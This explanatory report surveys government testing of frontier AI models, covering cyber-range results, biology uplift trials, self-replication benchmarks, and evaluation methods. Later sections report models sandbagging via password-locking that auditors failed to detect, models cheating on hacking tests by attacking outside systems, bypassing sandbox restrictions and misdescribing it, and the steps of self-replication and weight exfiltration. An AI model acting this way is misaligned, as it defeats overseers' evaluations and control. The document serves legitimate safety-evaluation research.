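Anthropic gave its partners the newer checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so the April report had described a weaker version than the one they received. The institute noted that its estimate of frontier models' abilities can change noticeably with a later version of an existing model.

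Sources differ on how often GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones. Press accounts of the institute's first report give two completions in ten attempts, while the institute's own article on cyber trends, published in May 2026, gives three in ten. The institute attributed the change in Mythos Preview's score to the new checkpoint but did not explain the change in GPT-5.5's. It may have run the test again or rescored an attempt. The later figure is better to quote because it is more recent and comes directly from the institute. On either figure, GPT-5.5 could finish the attack but usually didn't.

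Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was tested on the same range in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the leading American models. The testers had disabled the developers' safeguards on the American models.

| Model on The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
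| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Not stated | 6 in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 2 in 10, later given as 3 in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 (unnamed) | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was far behind the leaders but got slightly further than Opus 4.6, the best generally available closed model five months earlier, which Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had also completed the range. They gave the best results as six and seven completions in ten but did not name the models, so at least one model had done better than any named in the table.

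The range results also show why testers need both kinds of test. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker and older model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the range. Both open models seem to have been better at single puzzles than at long operations, a gap that short tasks alone would have missed. The institute considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has many short tasks and only a few ranges.

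### How the American centre combines its results

The US centre puts results from several sets of tasks onto one scale, using a method based on item response theory, which examiners use when candidates sit different papers. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability together, so a correct answer counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one.

On the centre's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The extra points change the chance of success less when a task is very easy or nearly impossible for both models.

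A single scale lets testers plot one trend line through many models, but each score is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. Kimi K3's score was based on one set of tasks, ExploitBench, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests could be run. ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software in Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack.

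Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The overall percentages understate this difference because a model can accumulate partial credit without ever achieving the most serious outcome.

When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

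### The newest models

Government scores for named models are harder to find for those that came after GPT-5.5. Up to 26 October 2026, no AISI post had a title announcing a cyber capability score for Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Such results can appear in a developer's system card instead, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 includes cyber tests by AISI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. AISI's September study of Astra measured how often the model carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, which concerns its behaviour rather than its ability.

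OpenAI placed Astra at the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. The most detailed public results for the model come from OpenAI and from Irregular, the firm that helped to build the institute's harder tasks. The cyber capability chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes no government score. Irregular's largest test set contains 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them but none of the seven hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 in total.

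OpenAI and Irregular differ on how Astra performs against well-protected targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (Irregular, 2026) reports that the abilities Irregular saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protections. OpenAI's own experts, however, watched Astra break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory, and described both as hardened. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

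Both findings could be right. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested without public internet access. The two firms may also mean different things by "hardened". A published government test on the same targets would help, particularly because OpenAI was assessing its own product.

In OpenAI's tests, too, models have outgrown benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model had learned about old flaws during training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another that it had already learned about. OpenAI has since dropped its own capture-the-flag tasks because they were too easy for its models.

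### From a range to a real network

The institute's ranges are easier than real networks in several ways. As of July 2026, they had no active defenders or defensive software. A model could set off any number of alarms without penalty, whereas a real security team might cut it off after the first. The designers also built in a complete route to the goal, which a well-run company tries hard to avoid leaving. The model started inside the network, so the test did not cover breaking in.

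The most important limitation of these tests may be that they don't account for alarms. The firm Irregular separately tests evasion, the ability to avoid detection. Astra's average success rate on evasion was 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws. This is one firm's test of two models, but it suggests that models can improve faster on test ranges without alarms than on networks with them.

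Other features of the tests can understate what a model could do in a real attack. The agent software is fairly simple, and models were still making progress when they reached the token limit. A determined attacker could pay for more tokens or direct the model by hand. This might offset some of the effect of the missing defences, but no published result shows how much.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone has directed it to and given it network access. The institute couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Three months later, the two governments described Kimi K3 in nearly the same words, though it had finished the range only once.

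I think that conclusion is about right, and it is more serious than it may sound because plenty of organisations have small, badly protected networks. Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that its release didn't cause a catastrophe, as Epoch AI reported. That is a fair argument against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with cyber safeguards and the institute tests models with such filters off.

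Both of the institute's ranges are becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. It says it is building harder ones with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and a response while the attack is under way. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers also used models to look for faulty security settings in the institute's own cloud platform. That exercise was defensive, so it can't replace a test against active defenders, but it used a working system rather than one built to be attacked.

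## Testing for biological, chemical and self-replication risks

Testers can let a model carry out a whole cyberattack on a cyber range without hurting anyone, but they can't safely run the equivalent test for a biological or chemical weapon, because success would mean making the weapon. Instead, they use written questions and safer laboratory work to measure separate skills that a weapon-maker would need, then estimate how much those skills would help a real person. That estimate is much less certain than the scores. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners got less help from models than experts had expected from the models' scores on written tests.

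### Questions, protocols and troubleshooting

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions. AISI has two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions about experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. People with PhDs or similar professional experience also answered the questions to provide a human baseline. Models first beat these experts in biology at the start of 2024.

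The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the models' lead as a percentage of the experts' score. A model 60% above a baseline of 38% therefore scores about 61%, not 98%.

| Test | Experts' score | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% higher, or about 61% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Not stated, but rising quickly |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% higher, or a little over 80% |
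| Troubleshooting from images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts since mid-2025 |

"Expert" is a fairly broad category here. It can include someone with four years in biosecurity policy, who may know less about failed experiments than a working virologist does.

The troubleshooting questions describe problems that come up during laboratory work, and the model has to suggest what went wrong. Some include pictures, such as a dish of bacterial colonies, and are worded as a beginner might ask them. These questions test the kind of help a novice would need more closely than a knowledge quiz does, because a novice can look up a method but may not understand why it failed.

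Testers also ask models to write complete protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Two AI models grade each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check that the grades were accurate. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and they take seconds to write one, while an expert needs several hours.

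AI models also grade the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to validate such graders. If they give higher marks for a fluent style that AI models share, that could explain part of the models' lead over human experts.

In another study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The increase in probability is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with a model, which is 2.7 times as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* treated the odds ratio as a ratio of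 probabilities when it described success as almost five times more likely. The study did not test whether people could follow the protocols they wrote.

### Agents that use and build biological tools

A model can also do some of the computer work itself. In one of the institute's tests, an agent must design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering. By late 2025, agents could find the necessary sequences in online databases from very general instructions, but they struggled to finish the design, for example by joining the pieces in the wrong order. Even so, AISI thought this kind of help might cut weeks of specialist work to days.

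Much of modern biology relies on specialised AI tools that design proteins or other molecules. RAND has pointed out that these tools normally require deep expertise, that AI agents may lower this barrier, and that few benchmarks test whether they can. Some developers keep their tools' code private to prevent misuse. In October 2026, the UK institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a test of how well this precaution works.

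*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to rebuild three published tools. Each agent received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, along with training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but had no internet access. A separate computer then ran the rebuilt tool on a task the agent hadn't seen and compared its score with the original's, so 100% means the copy matched the original on that one measure. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

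| Agent's model | Designing a protein sequence (ProteinMPNN) | Designing molecules (unnamed closed tool) | Generating protein structures (RFdiffusion3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 109.5% | 100.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 76.7% | 99.9% | 18.2% |

The agents did well on the two simpler tools and failed on the most complex one. GPT-5.6 Sol's agent scored 99.6% by returning structures already known to science instead of building a tool that could generate new ones, so its score isn't a success. Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempt, but its structures almost entirely lacked one of the main shapes found in natural proteins. The time limit may explain some of the failure, since even the original tool's training code scored 0% after 12 hours.

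The high scores also need careful interpretation. The molecule tool's score measured only whether its output was chemically valid, not whether the molecules would do anything useful or harmful. For ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022, another AI model found possible signs that the agents remembered details of the original in 17 of 24 attempts. Memory is unlikely to fully explain the result, though, because ProteinMPNN's own training code reached only 89% in the same 12 hours, well below Opus 5. The agent must have adapted the method to the time available or tuned it to the measure.

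An average attempt cost between about $13 and $31, depending on the tool. Withholding the full paper made little difference. On ProteinMPNN, the average across the four models was 84.5% with the abstract alone and 92.2% with the paper. Hiding the code but describing the method may therefore give a developer little protection, at least for a simple tool. However, the agents had the training data, and someone without it would have a harder job, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest looking further at controls on data.

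All the models in the table were already available. The team also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task, so the results leave out one of the strongest models of the time.

### The laboratory trial

Results like these concern work at a computer. Testing whether models help people at a laboratory bench requires a study in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, ran one between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results.

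Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a general lesson in using AI models, but no scientific instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

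The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five without (6.6%).

The group with models made somewhat more partial progress. In growing cells, the most successful of the core tasks, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the group with models reached the step. The researchers later pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

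Nine completions are far too few to show that models made no difference. The confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because the pooled analysis makes anything much above 2.6 times unlikely for those models and users.

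The participants also did each task separately, in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. A real group would have to set up its own laboratory and combine the tasks, so the trial can't show how much a model would help with a whole project.

### Why test scores and practical help differ

Beginners can't draw out everything a model knows. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using models averaged 28%, about half the 55% to 61% that recent models scored alone, probably because novices ask worse questions and can't tell which answers to trust.

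*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that using models raised novices' overall accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On a long-form virology test, however, the group with models scored 53% and the group without them scored 58%, a difference too small to conclude much from.

Another explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If a lack of practical skill were the main obstacle, better models might not make much difference.

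Some evidence now suggests that poor technique wasn't the main obstacle, at least in the DNA assembly task. The trial originally counted 56 people with models who had requested the right materials, of whom only 12 had finished the task, which suggested that poor technique had stopped most of them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records. They found that many people had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 had made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

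Those 29 may also have been more able than the other participants, so 41% could be too high for the rest. But choosing the materials was a purely computational step, and the models had often given bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's models were mostly from the first half of 2025, and even GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. The trial's result is now a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a current model, and only another laboratory trial could show how much has changed.

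AISI has also run laboratory studies with novices. It reported that they can succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for the cell task. AISI gave neither success rates nor a comparison with people who had no model, so its finding can't establish whether having a model makes novices more likely to succeed.

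### What stays secret and who takes part

There are good reasons to keep much of this work secret. A list of the hardest steps in making a weapon would help someone trying to make one, and so would a record of which model got them right. A published question set could also end up in later models' training data and stop being a fair test.

AISI shares its chemical and biological findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments, according to its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). In the United States, other agencies participate through the TRAINS taskforce. Neither country publishes a full list of who took part in a particular test.

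Britain added another body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

The UK institute (AISI) has published much less about biological testing than about cyber testing. It has released cyber scores for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and other named models. Of the posts it had listed by 26 October 2026, only two had titles about biological models or tools. Both appeared that day, and neither was about testing an unreleased frontier model. The joint reports of 2024 did include biology results for a named model, so public reporting of these results has declined as models have become more capable.

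Readers can check the general method, the expert baselines and the direction of the trend, and can compare the institute's claims with outside work such as the Active Site trial. They can't check whether the secret tasks are the ones that matter most to a weapon-maker, or how a particular new model performed on them. There is even less public evidence on chemistry, and most of it is models' scores on questions. A developer's system card may fill some of these gaps, but the developer decides what to include.

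### Breaking self-replication into parts

The institute also tests for self-replication, which could cause harm without a malicious user. A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running might be very hard to shut down, so AISI treats self-replication as one of the abilities a model would need to escape human control. Here too, testers can't let the whole process happen on the open internet, so they test the individual steps.

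*RepliBench*, the institute's benchmark from spring 2025, divides self-replication into four areas. A model has to obtain resources such as money and computing power, get a copy of its own weights out of the developer's systems, install itself on new machines, and stay there for a long time. The benchmark's 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The first five models tested succeeded at many parts of this process, but the researchers judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication.

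The institute tracks progress on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models also became better at working alone in general over much the same period. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, their success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

Despite the 60% figure, AISI considered real-world success unlikely because a model would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, a model would complete all four only 13% of the time, and its chances were lower than that at the later stages. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on other machines and stay there. The tasks are also simplified, so passing a mock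 identity check doesn't mean that a model could get past a real bank's. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

That judgement is from December 2025, and part of it may already be out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) describes copies spreading in a chain across machines in different places, the step that models had struggled with most. The paper warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to deliberately release a self-copying agent. A leading closed model acting on its own initiative would still need to steal or recreate its own weights, and might need specialised hardware to run them.

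This remaining obstacle is serious, but it depends as much on the developer's security and the price of hardware as on the model's skill. The weights of open-weight models are already public, so nobody needs to steal them. As of 26 October 2026, no later AISI post had a title announcing new self-replication scores. In March, the institute published a related benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the sealed environments that testers run them in.

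### Areas with little testing before release

Persuasion is probably the most important ability that the UK institute studies closely but does not visibly include in its pre-release tests. In December 2025 it published large experiments in *Science* on what makes chatbots persuasive, and the Trends Report from the same month found that models were becoming more persuasive. Yet neither of the joint pre-deployment reports of 2024 covered persuasion, and no post AISI has listed since then has a title linking a persuasion result to a launch. Persuasion isn't part of the American centre's stated focus either. These experiments need many human participants, which makes them hard to fit into a week or two of access.

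Emotional dependence is even harder to test before release, because it develops as people use a product over time. AISI found that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The government can learn from this how many people could be affected, but not whether the next model will affect them more than the last.

AISI has also published work on how models treat their users. In April 2026 it reported that the wording of a question affects how much a model flatters the user, and in June it released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether a system admits to being an AI when asked. It has also developed a way to measure how much models help with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. Governments could run tests like these on an unreleased model fairly quickly, but AISI presented them as research, not as results from a model's launch.

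The Trends Report doesn't list nuclear or radiological weapons among the areas of testing. This is weak evidence that nobody tests for them, because so much weapons work is classified.

Specialised biological tools may be the largest gap in testing. The UK institute's published chemistry and biology tests concentrate on general-purpose language models, and its access agreements are with the companies that make them. Universities and research institutes also build powerful biological models, often with far less computing power. Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August 2026 that AI had helped to compose complete working genomes, and that 16 of the designs became viruses able to infect and kill bacteria, Hindustan Times reported. The UK institute has begun to study whether removing dangerous data before training can make openly released protein models safer. It found that this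 worked, but that further training could undo it.

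## Checking that a score reflects what the model can do

A model's score on a hacking or biology test can be too low because the testers gave the model poor instructions or too little computing power, a task was broken, or the model refused or held back. It can also be too high if the model reached the answer in a way the task didn't allow. Before a launch, a score that is too low is probably the more dangerous error, since the developer might then release the model with weaker protections than it needs. Testers look for both errors in much the same way, by changing the set-up to see whether the score changes and by reading transcripts, the full records of what the model did.

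### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists the main techniques. Testers can prompt the model to plan or to split a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, or generate several answers and keep the best. They can also put the model inside agent software that lets it revise its work in steps, or set up several copies to criticise one another. The institute cites research estimating that such techniques can improve a model's performance as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the computing power.

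Methods for doing this varied so much that lessons from one model or task were hard to apply to another, so AISI gave all its teams one checklist. In the order in which a tester would need them, the main steps are:

1. Set a baseline score to measure any improvement against.
2. Choose the type of analysis that the experiment needs.
3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Find and fix the worst failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, including asking the model to reason in writing.
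5. Keep the tasks for adjusting the set-up separate from the tasks for the final score.
6. Report the result in the same format as other teams, including techniques that made no difference.

Testers need separate tasks for tuning and scoring because if they try fifty prompts on the same tasks and report the best score, part of that score will be luck. *Best Practice* (2026), by the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five for trying things out by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Testers shouldn't look at the last set until they have finished tuning.

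Splitting the tasks this way makes the final score less precise. With a set the size of AISI's 70 cyber tasks, the score would come from only 14 to 21 tasks. The percentages are a starting point, and the tuning share can be much smaller if the test set is very large.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities also depends on whose use of it they want to estimate. A well-funded group could build a system of many cooperating agents, while a beginner might only type questions. AISI therefore uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to the skills, knowledge and money of different kinds of attacker.

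### Refusals, faults and broken tasks

Some failures have little to do with a model's ability. METR's (2024) guidance for evaluators separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A crashed tool would be a spurious failure. Testers can repair the tool and run the task again, correct that one run by hand, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success may overstate the model's ability, since the model might have failed later anyway. A bad plan by the model would be a real failure. Testers can try to improve the model's planning on practice tasks beforehand, but they have to accept any such failures that remain in the final test.

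Software can find open refusals by searching for typical phrases, but "soft refusals", in which a model avoids a task without openly declining it, are harder to spot. AISI found some when it reviewed its past testing runs. The network knows of no robust way to prevent unintended refusals, so testers have to look for them in the transcripts.

A model can also run badly without anyone noticing. To save money, a provider may store the model's weights with less precision or limit how much text the model can take in at once. Testers who run a model themselves may format its input wrongly. The network advises them to try a few tasks first and compare the results with the developer's published scores. An unreleased model may have no published scores, so government testers would have to use the developer's private figures instead.

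A broken task lowers the score of every model that doesn't cheat, because none of them can solve it. Testers can catch some of these faults by doing small trial runs and by reading the failed runs afterwards. Grading can go wrong too. If an AI model marks the answers, the network wants testers to compare a sample of its marks with marks given by people.

### What a larger computing budget reveals

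Testers often stop a run after a set number of tokens. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated the growth in cyber ability. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, showed that evaluators needed larger token budgets to understand recent models. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, measured how much difference the limit makes.

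For about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks, models needed at least 10 million tokens to find a solution, and some solutions took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models in the study of short hacking tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token cap, so even those scores understate what the models could do.

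The token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take a person longer also take a model more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long would need about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much faster than that formula predicts, so they can only be very rough.

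Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The leaders' horizon was therefore about 3 times as long as the other model's at the low cap and about 3.5 times as long at the high one.

Because newer models gain more from a larger token budget, a low cap also makes progress look slower. For models from the past year, the trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which divides the doubling time by 1.6. If the same ratio applied to AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, the horizon would double about every three months. But the earlier estimate covers a longer period, so this is only a rough indication of how much the cap might matter.

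Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. AISI researchers ran six models on five other benchmarks and compared the scores at the usual published budget with those at a larger one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports these average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics, 12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
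| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, every model had stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. It hasn't published this comparison for its own biology questions, and the two sets of written questions in the table gave conflicting results, so the effect of a low cap on the biology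 scores is unknown.

More attempts can also make a score too high. In half of the runs on these five benchmarks, the model saw its score for each answer and could submit up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, trying again added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Either way, the main results gave credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The feedback is fairly realistic for cyber tests, because a hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked. It is less so for laboratory procedures, where someone asking for help can't check each answer so easily.

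Testing with large budgets is expensive and slow, which is awkward when testers have a week with a model. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the point beyond which a larger budget no longer brings harder tasks within reach. It has also released a tool, optstop, that ends a test early where the estimate is already precise. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a cheaper method, which could distinguish successive generations of models using statistical fits to 20 runs with a cap of 1 million tokens. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. The cheaper method is much less useful for predicting which new tasks a new model will solve, which may be what testers most want to know before a launch.

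### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also sandbag, meaning score badly on purpose. If it recognised that it was being tested, it could hide a dangerous ability until after its release. AISI checked its past testing runs across many models and found no overt signs of this. This offers limited reassurance because a later experiment showed that AISI's researchers could easily miss sandbagging.

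AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes the experiment, a contest between two teams. The red team, which included researchers from FAR.AI, prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform unless a secret trigger was present, a technique called password-locking. The other three were decoys. To mislead the blue team, some models also had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which of five tests, which covered general reasoning, science questions, programming, hacking and tic-tac-toe.

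AISI tried ten detection methods, some only after the game. In the first phase, which took 160 person-hours, the blue team couldn't retrain the models. It read transcripts by hand and with software, and tried prompts designed to elicit an admission of underperformance. These black-box methods failed. The red team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model so closely that their mistakes looked genuine.

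The blue team also used linear probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes detected one sandbagger, code-named Cedar, on several tests. But the double negatives also triggered the probes on a harmless model, and the probes failed entirely on the other sandbagger, Oak.

By the end of this phase, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly. Taylor and Bloom report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the team put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models. The team gave one of the real sandbaggers a 25% chance and described that model as "the only model that should be deployed".

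In the second phase, the team could also train the models on examples of a task done well. A single correct example from the test itself restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Training on a different test often didn't help when a model sandbagged selectively.

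The team classified two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the average from tossing a coin. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but wrongly flagged the other two harmless models and missed Oak. It had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking tasks, and a later analysis found that this training would have greatly improved Oak's performance on them.

Testers who mainly want an accurate score may only need to remove sandbagging, without proving it was there. To do so, they would need permission to retrain the model, which many outside testers don't have. They would also need correct examples of the task, which are hard to produce for open-ended research and risky to write for a weapons procedure. AISI still wants better detection, because a model that hides its abilities might be deceptive in other ways.

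The game may have been harder for the blue team than a real case would be. The red team built the underperformance into the models, so the models didn't have to work out when to fail. A model with its own reasons to sandbag probably would have to work this out, and might reveal it in its written reasoning. In a trial game, the blue team easily caught a model that made obviously deliberate mistakes. But a model with its own reasons to sandbag might also resist the retraining that worked here. Nor is written reasoning a dependable safeguard, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests undetected when instructed to.

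### Answers reached by forbidden routes

Cheating can make a score too high. AISI uses the word for any action that is out of scope or against the rules and that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Its July 2026 study of cheating covered five models in its hacking tests. Nobody had prompted them to cheat, and all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

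| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Five attempts at each of 95 tasks would give 475 runs, which also fits the other percentages. If that total is right, Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 37 runs. AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It thinks the developer's training methods matter a good deal, but five models from two companies are too few to settle that.

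The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task (including the ones they were running on) and probed the test software for the answer. OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched online, while Anthropic's more often tried to bypass their test environment's restrictions.

In one case, staff had accidentally made a task impossible. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

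To measure cheating across so many runs, the institute used another language model as a monitor to review the reasoning and actions in each run and label both individual actions and the run as a whole. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed.

AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some attempts. The estimate of missed cases may be too low, since it depends on examples that people could spot. Any remaining false alarms would inflate the rates.

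The rates count cheating attempts, which don't inflate a score if the testers catch them. AISI staff manually review transcripts for all the capability results the institute publishes, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results. It can't guarantee this, because the reviewers could have missed some. AISI also warns that pressure to keep up with faster releases may leave too little time for this review.

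Asking the model is not a reliable check, because the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the rules had allowed the action, and may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

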